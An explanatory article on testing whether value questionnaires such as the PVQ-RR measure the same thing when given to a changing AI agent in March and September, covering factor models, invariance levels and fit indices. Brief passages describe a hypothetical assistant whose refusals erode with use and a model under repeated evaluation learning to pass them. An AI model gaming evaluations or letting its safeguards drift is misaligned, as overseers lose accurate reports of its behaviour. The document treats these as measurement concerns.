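# Longitudinal measurement invariance of value instruments for AI agents that change over time

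## What value questionnaires measure and how AI agents change

A value questionnaire is a set of short statements that a respondent rates. From the ratings, psychologists estimate how much the respondent prioritises aims such as caring for others, staying safe or gaining power. They wrote these questionnaires for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can also give them to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Many agents keep notes and learned procedures between days, so an agent in September is not quite the same system it was in March. Giving it the same questionnaire on both dates seems like an easy way to find out whether its values have changed.

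Suppose a small company has used such an assistant since March. In March the assistant rated three statements about caring for people close to it at 4, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, an average of 4.33. In September it rated all three at 5. The score could have risen in three different ways.

One possible explanation is value drift, meaning that the assistant now gives more weight to the welfare of the people it works with, which should show in its conduct as well as its ratings. Another is that its priorities are the same but it now interprets or answers the questionnaire differently. Six months of notes about one team may have changed which people it counts as "close to" it, or an instruction to sound upbeat may have raised all its ratings. Psychologists call this a response shift. An instrument has measurement invariance when respondents with the same underlying priority give the same distribution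 of answers, regardless of their group or the occasion.

The remaining possibility is noise. A language model usually draws its output at random from a distribution over possible outputs, so the same assistant may answer 4 and then 5 within one afternoon. Here only two ratings changed, by one step each, which is very weak evidence of drift or response shift. Small changes in the prompt can shift answers at least as much. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. Drift, response shift and noise can also occur together, so the rise of 0.67 may combine all three.

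### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic values listed ten values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same range into 19. They define a value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and guides the choices of a person or group. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, define a value as what someone considers important, a belief as what they take to be true, and a preference as what they pick over something else. An assistant that always picks one programming library over another has shown a preference, but perhaps not a value or a belief.

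Earlier psychologists had listed values, and Schwartz added the claim that values form a circle in which each motivation blends into the next. A single act can serve neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides usually conflict. Defying an authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. The theory fixes the order of values around the circle but not the distances between them. Schwartz has always held that the boundaries between values are somewhat arbitrary, so researchers can divide the circle into two broad values or 19 narrow ones. The usual coarse division has four parts.

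| Part of the circle | What it emphasises | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | New ideas, actions and experiences | Self-direction (thought, action), stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | One's own interests | Achievement, power (dominance, resources) |
| Conservation | Self-restriction, order, avoiding change | Security (personal, societal), tradition, conformity (rules, interpersonal) |
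| Self-transcendence | The good of others above one's own | Benevolence (caring, dependability), universalism (concern, nature, tolerance) |
| On the borders | Elements of both neighbours | Hedonism, face (keeping up one's public image), humility |

In Schwartz's circle of values, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. This gives a rough check on whether the assistant's values have changed. If caring really has become more important to it, universalism should hold steady or rise and power should fall. A rise in all 19 values at once looks much more like a change in how the assistant uses the scale. But psychologists found the circle by comparing many people with one another, and one agent's changes over time may not follow it.

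Schwartz and colleagues trace every basic value in their theory to at least one of three requirements of human existence: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. A language model has no body, so it is unclear what its high rating for hedonism refers to.

### The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's first instrument listed abstract values, and respondents rated each one as a guiding principle in their life. Adolescents and people with less education had more trouble with this, so he turned to portraits. The final version for the 19 values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It has 57 items, three for each value, which is the minimum the usual statistical analysis needs. Each item is one sentence about what matters to a person, and the respondent rates how much that person is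 like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One item for benevolence–caring reads: "It is important to her to take care of people she is close to."

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, explain that the items never mention the word "values" because people may not have put their values into words. The scale has two options for "unlike me" and four for "like me" because people tend to think it socially desirable to call values important, so finer distinctions are needed at the top. They tested the questionnaire's reliability, meaning here how well the three items for a value agree with each other, on 53,472 people. Cronbach's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) averaged 0.70. It passed 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups for 15 of the 19 values, but in only 4 groups for humility. A shift in an agent's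 humility score would therefore be weak evidence of any change in the agent, since the three humility items agree poorly even in people.

The procedure is much the same with language models. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) put all 57 items into a single prompt and told the models to give ratings without explanations.

Researchers then usually centre the scores. They average the three ratings for a value and subtract the respondent's average over all 57 items. With $x_{vj}$ for the rating of item $j$ of value $v$, the centred score is

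$$c_v = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} x_{vj} \; - \; \frac{1}{57}\sum_{u=1}^{19}\sum_{j=1}^{3} x_{uj}$$

Two people may rank their values in the same order while one gives higher ratings throughout. Centring removes that difference. It also fits the theory, in which values affect behaviour through trade-offs, so what matters is their relative importance. Across Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, the median centred score was 0.79 for benevolence–caring and −1.40 for power–dominance.

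Centring can change the conclusion about the assistant. If its average over all 57 items rose from about 3.9 in March to about 4.5 in September, its centred score for caring would rise only from roughly 0.4 to roughly 0.5, and most of the apparent change would disappear. However, the 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so none of them can change alone. If the assistant raised its three power–dominance ratings from 1 to 4 and left every other answer the same, its overall average would rise by 9/57, about 0.16, and its centred score for caring would fall by the same amount, making it look slightly less caring. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), therefore specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not. Centring also does not help when a response shift affects only some items, as it would if the assistant came to interpret "people she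 is close to" differently.

### What makes a score a measure of something

An item is a single statement with its rating scale. A construct is the unobserved attribute that a group of items is meant to measure, such as benevolence. Statisticians represent the construct with a latent variable, a quantity they infer from answers that vary together. They infer it using a factor model, an equation that links each answer to the latent variable. The latent variable may not be the construct the researcher had in mind. For example, answers to three benevolence items could vary together, and so yield a latent variable, because an AI agent tends to agree with kind-sounding sentences.

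Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the framework of the American Educational Research Association and its partner bodies, names five sources of such evidence. Lin goes through them for language models:

- Content, or whether the items cover the construct. A model may also have met the items in its training data and be repeating familiar text.
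- Response processes, or whether respondents arrive at an answer in the way that the interpretation assumes. A person compares the portrait with themselves. A model predicts the next piece of text, and it is an open question what that has to do with comparison.
- Internal structure, or whether the answers group together as the theory predicts.
- Relations to other variables, which for an agent means above all whether a high score on caring goes with caring behaviour.
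- Consequences of using the scores, for instance whether researchers end up reporting a bias in the training data as a stable trait of the model.

Lin stresses that validity is a property of a particular interpretation of the scores, not of the questionnaire itself. Changing the respondent changes what a score could mean. Validating the PVQ-RR with thousands of people therefore does not make it valid for a language model, and validating a questionnaire on one version of an agent does not automatically make it valid for the same agent after six months of use.

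Lin also cites a stricter view from Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Ideally, an instrument for tracking an agent would meet this condition, because reading the assistant's higher score as value drift assumes both that the assistant has the value and that a change in it raised the score. The condition is hard to meet, however, and researchers do plenty of useful work with human questionnaires without fully demonstrating that it holds.

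### How an agent changes

A system's adaptation to its experience after release is usually called continual learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) sorts it into three levels by where the adaptation takes place.

In-context learning happens inside the context window, the text the model reads when it produces an answer. During a session, the window fills with instructions, documents and the model's own replies, which all affect what it does next. The effect ends with the session. Storage-based learning adds an external store that the agent can write to and read from in later sessions. Examples are memory files and skills (saved instructions for a particular kind of task). Parameter-based learning changes the system itself, typically its weights, the numbers the model acquired in training. An agent can combine all three. A system with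 none of them is "frozen" and responds to a given input in the same way for every user on every date.

The store can hold more than remembered facts. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) include user preferences, open commitments, permissions and credentials, and point out that old records can steer new behaviour. Without any change to the model's weights, a skill the agent derived from one success may run again in a situation it does not fit, or a summary from months ago may override fresh evidence simply because it ranks higher in the search.

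Weight updates in live use are rarer. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), this kind of continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for frontier models in January 2026. It would also be harder to undo, because someone can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. So in ordinary use today, an agent changes mostly through the text in its context, memory files and skills.

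Pacchiardi and colleagues give a compact notation for all of this. The agent's state after turn $t$ of session $s$ is $z_{s,t}$, which takes in previous inputs and outputs, memories, weights and settings. An update mechanism moves the state on, using the latest input, the agent's output and the feedback from its surroundings. The agent draws its response to an input $x$ from the distribution

$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

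For a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ at every turn and session, so the distribution of answers depends only on the input. For any other system, the same question can produce a different distribution of answers in September than in March.

If $x$ is a PVQ-RR item, the distribution covers the ratings 1 to 6. The assistant's higher score could come from noise, value drift or response shift. Noise is the difference between two draws from the same state's distribution. Value drift and response shift both involve a new state with a new distribution, and the distribution for a single item is not enough to distinguish them.

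Pacchiardi and colleagues' framework allows for a distinction between value drift and response shift. Alongside the system's full state, they define a behavioural profile $b_{s,t}$, a much smaller description of what the system can do and tends to do, similar to how psychologists describe a person by traits rather than by their whole past. Value drift is a change in the profile, while a response shift is a change elsewhere in the state that alters the ratings. But nobody observes the profile directly, and the questionnaire was supposed to estimate it.

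### Why one test at release is not enough

Developers and outside evaluators mostly test the version of a system that is about to ship and assume the results describe the system people will use. This assumption is reasonable for a frozen system, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that it fails for one that learns, both because the system changes over time and because copies of the same release diverge as they meet different users and tasks. Safeguards that run after release do not fully make up for this, since developers calibrate them on the released version.

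The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights update with use. Many users who push back on its refusals have legitimate reasons, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. Although no one attacks it, the results of its original refusal test no longer describe its behavior.

How much of this has happened is unclear. The Oxford example is a thought experiment. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite existing language models that lose accuracy or give up their safeguards over a long context, but for storage and weights they mostly reason by analogy from one-off training. In one of their cases, developers rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality, and it then began to mention goblins more often. Such training is deliberate and concentrated, and months of ordinary note-taking may well change an agent less. The argument against relying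 on a single test still holds if the changes are small, because it requires only that the agent's state changes by an amount nobody knows in advance.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a full evaluation after every adaptation infeasible for systems that adapt often and to each user separately. A value questionnaire with 57 ratings takes little effort to repeat, but the test can itself change the agent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises this concern about weights, since a model under constant evaluation may learn to pass evaluations. A memory file is enough to cause a milder version of the problem. If the assistant saved its March ratings, it may look them up in September, and a perfectly stable score would then show only that it kept a record of its answers.

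## The factor model over time and the levels of invariance

Before a researcher can interpret a difference between the assistant's March and September scores as a change in its values, they have to check that the questionnaire worked the same way each time. Psychometricians, who study how to measure psychological attributes, have a formal definition of "works the same way" and a series of statistical tests for it. They developed these mainly to compare groups of people, but the definition and tests also apply to one set of respondents measured on different dates.

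### Meredith's definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, calls a set of answers measurement invariant when

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

for every combination of $x$, $w$ and $v$. Here $x$ stands for the answers, $w$ for the latent value, and $v$ for anything that sorts respondents, such as sex or age. $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once someone knows how much a respondent values caring, learning the respondent's group tells them nothing more about how the respondent will answer. Meredith credits the definition to a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh.

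To apply the definition of invariance over time, a researcher lets $v$ be the date. Even if invariance holds, the assistant's March and September scores may differ, because $w$ may have changed.

The definition always refers to a particular $v$. Meredith notes that a test may be invariant between the sexes but not once researchers divide each sex by age. Likewise, a questionnaire that works the same way in March and September may work differently under two wordings of the September prompt.

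Meredith's equation also covers the whole distribution of answers, including their spread. His reason comes from hiring, where two groups of applicants may be equally qualified but scores may vary more in one of them. Applicants with the same qualifications then have different chances of clearing the cut-off depending on their group. Similarly, if a company set an alert for whenever the assistant's caring score fell below 4, it would get more alerts if the assistant's answers became noisier, even if its values hadn't changed.

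Nobody can check the equation directly, because $w$ is unobserved.

### Three explanations for one higher answer

Researchers therefore usually test invariance through the factor model. For item $j$ on occasion $t$, it is

$$x_{jt} = \tau_{jt} + \lambda_{jt}\,\eta_t + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

- $x_{jt}$ is the answer.
- $\eta_t$ is the latent value, here how much the respondent prioritises caring on that occasion.
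- $\tau_{jt}$ is the intercept, the answer to expect when the latent value is zero.
- $\lambda_{jt}$ is the loading, the change in the expected answer when the latent value rises by one unit.
- $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is the residual, everything else that affects the answer. It includes random noise and anything peculiar to that item, and it averages zero.

Suppose an item about caring has an intercept of 2.0 and a loading of 0.8, and the latent value is 3 on some arbitrary scale. The expected answer is 2.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. On a later occasion the expected answer is 4.8. Any of these changes would produce it:

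- The latent value rose to 3.5, since 2.0 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.8.
- The intercept rose to 2.4, since 2.4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8.
- The loading rose to 0.933, since 2.0 + 0.933 × 3 = 4.8.

When the average answer to an item rises, only a rise in the latent value is value drift. A higher intercept means the respondent gives a higher rating for the same level of caring about the value, perhaps because of an instruction to sound upbeat. A higher loading means the rating now depends more strongly on how much the respondent cares. Both are forms of response shift, and they can't be distinguished from drift using the average answer to one item.

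Several items together can, because they supply covariances as well as averages. The covariance of two items measures how much their answers rise and fall together across respondents. If the residuals of different items are unrelated, the covariance of items $j$ and $k$ on one occasion under the factor model is $\lambda_j \lambda_k \psi$, where $\psi$ is the variance of the latent value among respondents. In the example, the item above is item A, item B has intercept 2.4 and loading 0.6, and item C has intercept 1.5 and loading 1.0. The latent variance is 1 and the average latent value is 3.

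| What changed | Average of A, B, C | Covariance of A–B, A–C, B–C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4.4, 4.2, 4.5 | 0.48, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Latent value rose to 3.5 | 4.8, 4.5, 5.0 | 0.48, 0.80, 0.60 |
| A's intercept rose to 2.4 | 4.8, 4.2, 4.5 | 0.48, 0.80, 0.60 |
| A's loading rose to 0.933 | 4.8, 4.2, 4.5 | 0.56, 0.93, 0.60 |

When the latent value rises, all three averages rise in proportion to their loadings. When only A's intercept rises, the averages of B and C don't change. A higher loading for A gives the same averages as a higher intercept, but it also increases A's covariance with B and C. If the only change were that respondents differed more in how much they value caring, all three covariances would grow by the same factor.

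The tests below can detect a response shift only when it affects some items more than their loadings would predict. Suppose an instruction to sound upbeat raised the three intercepts by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The averages would then be 4.8, 4.5 and 5.0, exactly as if the latent value had risen to 3.5, and no analysis of these three items could tell the two cases apart. Similarly, multiplying every loading by the same number looks just like a change in the spread of the latent value. To rule out a shift that affects all the items evenly, a researcher needs evidence from outside the caring items, such as the assistant's conduct or its ratings for opposing values like power.

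### The four levels

Researchers fit the factor model to both occasions together, first with almost no parameters held equal across them. Each later step keeps the existing equality constraints and adds another.

| Level | What must be equal on both occasions | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The structure of the answers |
| Metric, or weak | The loadings as well | Variances of the latent values and their associations |
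| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts as well | Averages of the latent values |
| Strict, or residual | The residual variances as well | Raw scores, including their spread |

Configural invariance fails when the items stop grouping the same way. An assistant that has spent six months guarding clients' passwords might come to treat "take care of people she is close to" as a statement about security. The item would then vary with the security items instead of the other caring items, and there would be no single caring score to compare.

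The PVQ-RR's three items per value are not enough by themselves to test this on one occasion. The factor model estimates three loadings and three residual variances from only three variances and three covariances, so it normally fits perfectly. Putting both occasions into one model gives 21 variances and covariances against 16 parameters, which leaves five degrees of freedom for testing the model. For one value over two occasions, the later steps add few constraints, two for equal loadings and another two for equal intercepts.

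Metric invariance means that, for each item, a one-unit difference in caring changes the answer by the same amount on both dates. Researchers can then examine rank-order stability and predict change, according to *Developmental Dynamics of General and School-Subject-Specific Components of Academic Self-Concept*, a study of how pupils' views of themselves develop. For example, they could test whether the respondents who valued caring most in March still valued it most in September. They could not yet tell whether caring rose on average, because an item's intercept may have changed.

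Scalar invariance closes that gap, and Meredith's data illustrate what happens without it. He analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men aged about 53. On the Information test, part of a well-known intelligence scale, the men and women differed in a way that the common factors did not explain, which Meredith thought was almost certainly because the men had more education. If he was right, anyone who read the raw Information scores as ability would have counted schooling as ability. The model no longer fitted well when he required all sex differences to pass through the common factors and made the residual variances equal. Meredith stresses that researchers have to model the averages as well as the covariances to find such a difference, since a different intercept leaves the covariances unchanged.

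The need for strict invariance is more disputed. Meredith argued that fair testing requires it because the residual can contain bias. An item may depend on something besides the common factor, and the strength of that dependence may differ between groups. Strong invariance can still hold then, and the bias looks the same as a natural difference in residual variance. Even strict invariance does not quite prove that a test meets Meredith's weaker definition, which concerns only averages and covariances. He says that such a test "almost certainly" meets it but acknowledges that he has not proved this.

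Most applied researchers are content with scalar invariance. *Cross-lagged associations among family-supportive supervisory behaviors, leader–member exchange, and work engagement* uses data from 286 people surveyed twice. The full model failed at the residual step, but the researchers still compared the two occasions because they only wanted to compare latent variables.

Researchers who track an agent may want to compare raw averages, as the usual PVQ-RR scoring does. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reserves comparisons of raw scores for instruments that pass the strict test. Under the factor model, comparing averages does not require equal residual variances, because the expected average depends only on the intercepts, the loadings and the latent value. Residual variances do affect the spread of raw scores and their correlations with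 other measures. But this reasoning about averages assumes that ratings are continuous, and ratings from 1 to 6 are not.

### How researchers judge whether a level holds

Each version of the model implies certain averages and covariances, which will never match the observed ones exactly. The chi-square statistic, $\chi^2$, measures the mismatch. Researchers compare it with the model's degrees of freedom, $df$, the number of observed averages, variances and covariances minus the number of parameters the model estimates. If the model is right, chi-square should be close to its degrees of freedom. But chi-square also grows with the number of respondents, so in a large sample even a trivial mismatch looks statistically significant. Researchers therefore add fit indices, of which the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) are the most common:

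$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_B - df_B} \qquad\qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{df_M \, N}}$$

Here $M$ is the model under test, $B$ is a baseline model in which the items are unrelated, and $N$ is the number of respondents. If a model's chi-square is below its degrees of freedom, researchers count the difference as zero. A CFI of 1 or an RMSEA of 0 means there is no misfit beyond what chance would produce. Cipriani and colleagues use the common standards of Hu and Bentler, who count a CFI of 0.90 as acceptable and 0.95 as good, and an RMSEA of up to 0.08 as acceptable and up to 0.06 as good.

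*Longitudinal Factor Analysis* (2024), a tutorial from Stanford's Change Lab, uses cognitive scores, but the same steps apply to values. On two occasions, 204 participants took four verbal tests from the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. The configural model has a chi-square of 25.97 on 19 degrees of freedom, against 847.74 on 28 for the baseline model. That gives a CFI of 1 − 6.97/819.74 = 0.991 and an RMSEA of 0.042, which is a very good fit.

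The tutorial then requires equal loadings. Chi-square rises to 41.90 on 22 degrees of freedom, CFI falls to 0.976 and RMSEA rises to 0.067. These values would be acceptable or better for a model judged on its own, but the metric model is the configural model with three added constraints, so it should be judged by how much those constraints worsen the fit. Chi-square rose by 15.9 for three degrees of freedom, and an increase at least that large would occur in about one in 800 samples if the loadings were really equal.

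Cheung and Rensvold suggested in 2002 that a level of invariance be rejected if CFI drops by more than 0.01, and this is the usual limit. Cipriani and colleagues, citing a 2007 paper by Chen, also require that RMSEA rise by no more than 0.015. The Change Lab's loadings fail both criteria, with CFI dropping by 0.015 and RMSEA rising by 0.025, so the verbal tests do not relate to verbal ability in quite the same way on the two occasions.

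Researchers normally start with the loosest model and add constraints. According to *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, a review of methods for one family of factor models, this finds failures of invariance more accurately than starting from the assumption that all parameters are equal over time.

### What is special about answering twice

In a longitudinal study, the answers from March and September come from the same respondents and are not independent. Researchers therefore usually fit one model that contains both occasions instead of treating them as two groups, as they would when comparing women with men, whose answers come from different people.

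The residuals of the same item may therefore correlate over time. A person who looks after an elderly parent may rate "take care of people she is close to" highly on two dates six months apart, for reasons that have little to do with the other caring items. The factor model puts the effect of those reasons in the item's residual on both dates. Longitudinal models let each item's residual covary with its own residual on the other occasion. Without this covariance, the model would attribute the correlation to the latent variable and overestimate the stability of caring.

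Including these covariances is standard. *Examining the Factor Structure of the 39-Item and 15-Item Versions*, a study of a mindfulness questionnaire before and after a course of therapy, did so using a testing sequence from Widaman and colleagues. In the Change Lab's example, the four residual correlations were small, between about −0.03 and 0.09, and the tutorial dropped them. Such correlations could be much larger for an agent that looked up its saved March ratings.

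The other difference concerns the scale of the latent variable. Caring has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to choose them, usually by setting the latent average to 0 and the latent variance to 1 on the first occasion only. Later values are then in those units, so an average of 0.5 in September would mean half a March standard deviation above the March average. If the researcher fixed the average at 0 on both occasions, they would be assuming no drift, and any real rise would show up as higher intercepts.

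The later latent average can be estimated only if other parameters are held equal across occasions to keep the scale the same. The Change Lab's configural model assumes that the information test has the same loading and intercept on both occasions. The intercept is 19.78, the loading is 4.45 and the later average score is 48.51, so the latent average must have risen by (48.51 − 19.78)/4.45, or about 6.5 first-occasion standard deviations.

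The choice of that test was arbitrary, and the same calculation with the other three gives quite different answers.

| Test that carries the scale across | Implied rise in verbal ability, in first-occasion standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Information | 6.5 |
| Similarities | 5.8 |
| Vocabulary | 4.8 |
| Comprehension | 3.4 |

All four versions fit the data equally well because each is the same configural model written in different units. If scalar invariance held, the four tests would give the same estimate of the rise in ability, apart from sampling error. Here all four show a rise, but the largest estimate is almost twice the smallest. The participants improved so much that the direction is clear. An agent's values would probably change far less, so the choice of item could determine whether caring seemed to rise or fall.

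### Answers from 1 to 6

The factor model treats an answer as a number that can take any value, but the PVQ-RR allows only six answers. A respondent who answers 6 cannot go higher, and the step from 4 to 5 need not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. For ratings like these, methodologists assume an unobserved continuous response that five thresholds divide into six categories. The respondent answers 5 when the unobserved response falls between the fourth and fifth thresholds.

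When responses are ordered categories, thresholds replace the intercept. According to *Does strict invariance matter?*, a paper on comparing group averages with ordered categories, researchers typically set the intercept of the unseen response to zero, and the standard programs do so by default. Scalar invariance then requires equal loadings and equal thresholds, which is more demanding because the 57 items of the PVQ-RR have 57 intercepts but 285 thresholds.

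Thresholds can also describe response shifts that an intercept cannot. Suppose the thresholds lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the unseen response averages 1 with a residual standard deviation of 1. The expected rating is about 4.48. If the respondent becomes more willing to choose 5 over 4, so that the fourth threshold falls from 1 to 0.5, the expected rating rises to about 4.67, even though the respondent's priorities and the other four thresholds have not changed.

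Residual variance also matters more here than it does for continuous answers. If the thresholds stay the same and the residual standard deviation doubles to 2, the expected rating falls from 4.48 to about 4.27. Extra noise pushes some answers up and some down, but there is less room above than below, so the average moves towards the middle of the scale. Raising an agent's temperature, the setting that makes its output more random, might therefore lower its caring score a little without changing how much it prioritises caring. This is a good reason for researchers who compare raw average ratings to test strict invariance too.

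The unseen response needs its own conventions for zero and unit. *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance with Binary Data*, a forum post by a researcher trying to apply a 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues, lists that paper's conditions. The analyst:

- sets the latent average to 0 on the reference occasion and estimates it on the others;
- sets the residual variances to 1 on the reference occasion and estimates them on the others;
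- sets the loading of one chosen item, the marker, to 1 on every occasion;
- holds one threshold of each item equal over time, and a second threshold for the marker.

The last condition caused the poster's difficulty because it requires a second threshold, and an item with only two possible answers has just one. Six-point items have enough thresholds.

*Implications of Alternative Parameterizations in Structural Equation Models for Longitudinal Categorical Variables* describes another approach, which fixes each item's first threshold at 0 and its second at 1 on every occasion. The researcher can then estimate the mean and variance of the unseen response each time. These estimates are comparable over time only if the two thresholds did not actually change. That assumption would be awkward for an agent that rates nearly everything 4 or above, because the first two thresholds separate the lowest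 ratings and the agent's responses would provide almost no information about them.

*Factor structure and longitudinal measurement invariance of the K6* uses one such sequence. The K6 is a short questionnaire about psychological distress with five-point answers, and the study followed older people in China from 2010 to 2014. The researchers treated the answers as categories because most were bunched at one end of the scale. They went straight from the configural model to strong invariance, without testing the loadings separately. In the configural model, they fixed the latent average at 0 and the residual variances at 1 in both years. They freed both for 2014 to test strong invariance, then fixed the residual variances at 1 again to test strict invariance.

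Treating ratings as continuous can change the result. *Problematic smartphone use is more strongly associated with academic procrastination* compared students at two educational stages and first treated their answers as continuous. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered CFI by only 0.001, so metric invariance seemed to hold. When the analysis was repeated with thresholds, both the thresholds and the loadings differed significantly between the groups. The threshold differences were modest, 0.14 on average and 0.43 at most, and the starting model had problems of its own. The paper nevertheless abandoned the comparison of latent averages between the two groups.

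The limits for fit indices are also less settled for categorical data. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*, a study of a risk assessment for men on parole, followed recommendations for ordered data that allow CFI to fall by only 0.002 at the scalar step, a fifth of the usual allowance. WLSMV, the estimation method that researchers commonly use for categorical data, produces chi-square values whose plain difference does not follow a chi-square distribution, as *Psychometric Properties of the Parent-Infant Caregiving Touch Scale* explains. That study used a special difference test instead.

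Even with continuous answers, researchers can reach different verdicts from similar numbers. In the smartphone study's first analysis, equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.007, within the usual limit, but the rise in chi-square was highly significant, so the study called scalar invariance "only partially supported". *Reciprocal associations among fear of failure, academic buoyancy, and academic procrastination*, which followed primary school pupils over three waves, found the same drop in CFI for fear of failure, and chi-square rose by 35.5 for 8 degrees of freedom, also far more than chance would usually produce. That paper relied on the fit indices alone and concluded that the questionnaire measured the same thing at each wave. A researcher testing an agent should choose the criterion before seeing the results.

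### A worked reading: simulated men and women

Readers can practise on results from Cipriani and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could stand in for human volunteers while psychologists develop a questionnaire. In one of their four studies, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, impersonated 331 people from the United Kingdom. Each prompt gave the age and gender of a real survey respondent and asked for answers, on a six-point scale, to 25 items about skill with computers and other communication technology. The researchers used three wordings of the prompt and averaged the answers. They then split the simulated respondents into 153 men and 178 women and tested whether the questionnaire worked the same way for both.

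| Level | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 | 520 | 0.954 | |
| Metric | 1151.36 | 539 | 0.953 | −0.001 |
| Scalar | 1423.97 | 558 | 0.932 | −0.021 |
| Strict | 1455.27 | 583 | 0.931 | −0.001 |

The configural model fits well by CFI, though its RMSEA of 0.083 is slightly over the 0.08 limit. Constraining the loadings to be equal barely worsens the fit, so metric invariance holds. Constraining the intercepts to be equal lowers CFI by 0.021, about twice the 0.01 allowed, so scalar invariance fails. Fit changes little from the scalar to the strict model, but strict invariance fails too because the strict model keeps the equal intercepts.

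RMSEA is closer to its limit than CFI. Cipriani and colleagues report RMSEA only for the configural level, but the chi-squares imply values of about 0.083 at the metric level and 0.097 at the scalar level. This rise of 0.014 is just under their limit of 0.015, but they used adjusted versions of these statistics, so the estimate is too rough to show whether RMSEA passes. Their stated rule requires both indices to pass, though, and CFI clearly does not.

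The researchers interpret their results more generously. They write that the results give "limited evidence for scalar invariance", but they count their hypothesis of invariance across gender as supported, and in the abstract they describe the simulated data as showing "full" invariance across gender. Earlier in the same study, when they compared simulated with real respondents, they called metric invariance only partially supported because CFI dropped by 0.016 at the metric step. By that standard, a drop of 0.021 should not count as support for scalar invariance.

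So a researcher could use these data to ask whether confidence in solving computer problems is as strongly related to confidence in communicating online among simulated men as among simulated women. They could not conclude that either group feels more competent overall, because the gender in the prompt shifted answers to some items by more than a difference in overall confidence would explain. They might be able to identify those items and let only their intercepts differ between the groups, a remedy called partial invariance. The test is also weaker than one with 331 independent respondents, because all 331 are the same model with different prompts.

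The result varied with the questionnaire. A scale about noticing climate change, also first developed with human respondents, did much worse across simulated gender, with CFI falling from 0.827 at the configural level to 0.640 at the scalar level. The two scales that Cipriani and colleagues built from simulated answers passed every level, and CFI fell by no more than 0.003 at any step, probably because the researchers had picked items that grouped well in GPT-4o-mini's own answers. The PVQ-RR, like the two scales that failed, was written for and tested on people.

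## What a failed invariance test means

Suppose the company tests the assistant's March and September answers and the equal-intercepts step fails. The failure may be a measurement fault that the company has to correct before it can compare the two scores. It may also be a finding, since something in those six months changed how the assistant answers.

Medical researchers face the same choice. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes patients with life-threatening diseases who reported stable or even improving quality of life. For a drug trial this is a distortion, but for someone studying how people live with illness it may be the main result. The paper also recounts a 1979 evaluation by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, though in interviews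 they called the programme beneficial. Howard attributed this to a change in their standard for what counts as dogmatic. An assistant that has read six months of notes about its colleagues' troubles might likewise rate itself lower on caring because it now expects more of a caring person.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager sorted changes in self-ratings into three types. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, define them as follows:

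- **Gamma change** is a change in what the respondent understands the attribute to be. "Peer leadership" may mean something quite different to employees after a training course about it.
- **Beta change** is a change in the respondent's standard of measurement while the attribute keeps its meaning. The respondent rates a behaviour 2 at first and later rates identical behaviour 3.
- **Alpha change** is the change in ratings that remains once a researcher has ruled out gamma and beta change. For a value questionnaire, it is value drift.

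Gamma change makes comparing the two scores almost meaningless, because they measure different things. Researchers therefore check for it before beta change. In the factor model, gamma change shows up as a failure of configural invariance, and beta change as a failure of metric or scalar invariance.

Jabrayilov, Emons and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample*, followed this order with 450 psychotherapy patients. They compared each patient's first and last questionnaires, reasoning that response shifts would be easiest to find over the longest interval. The factor structure was nearly the same both times, and only two items showed beta change, which had a negligible effect on the scores.

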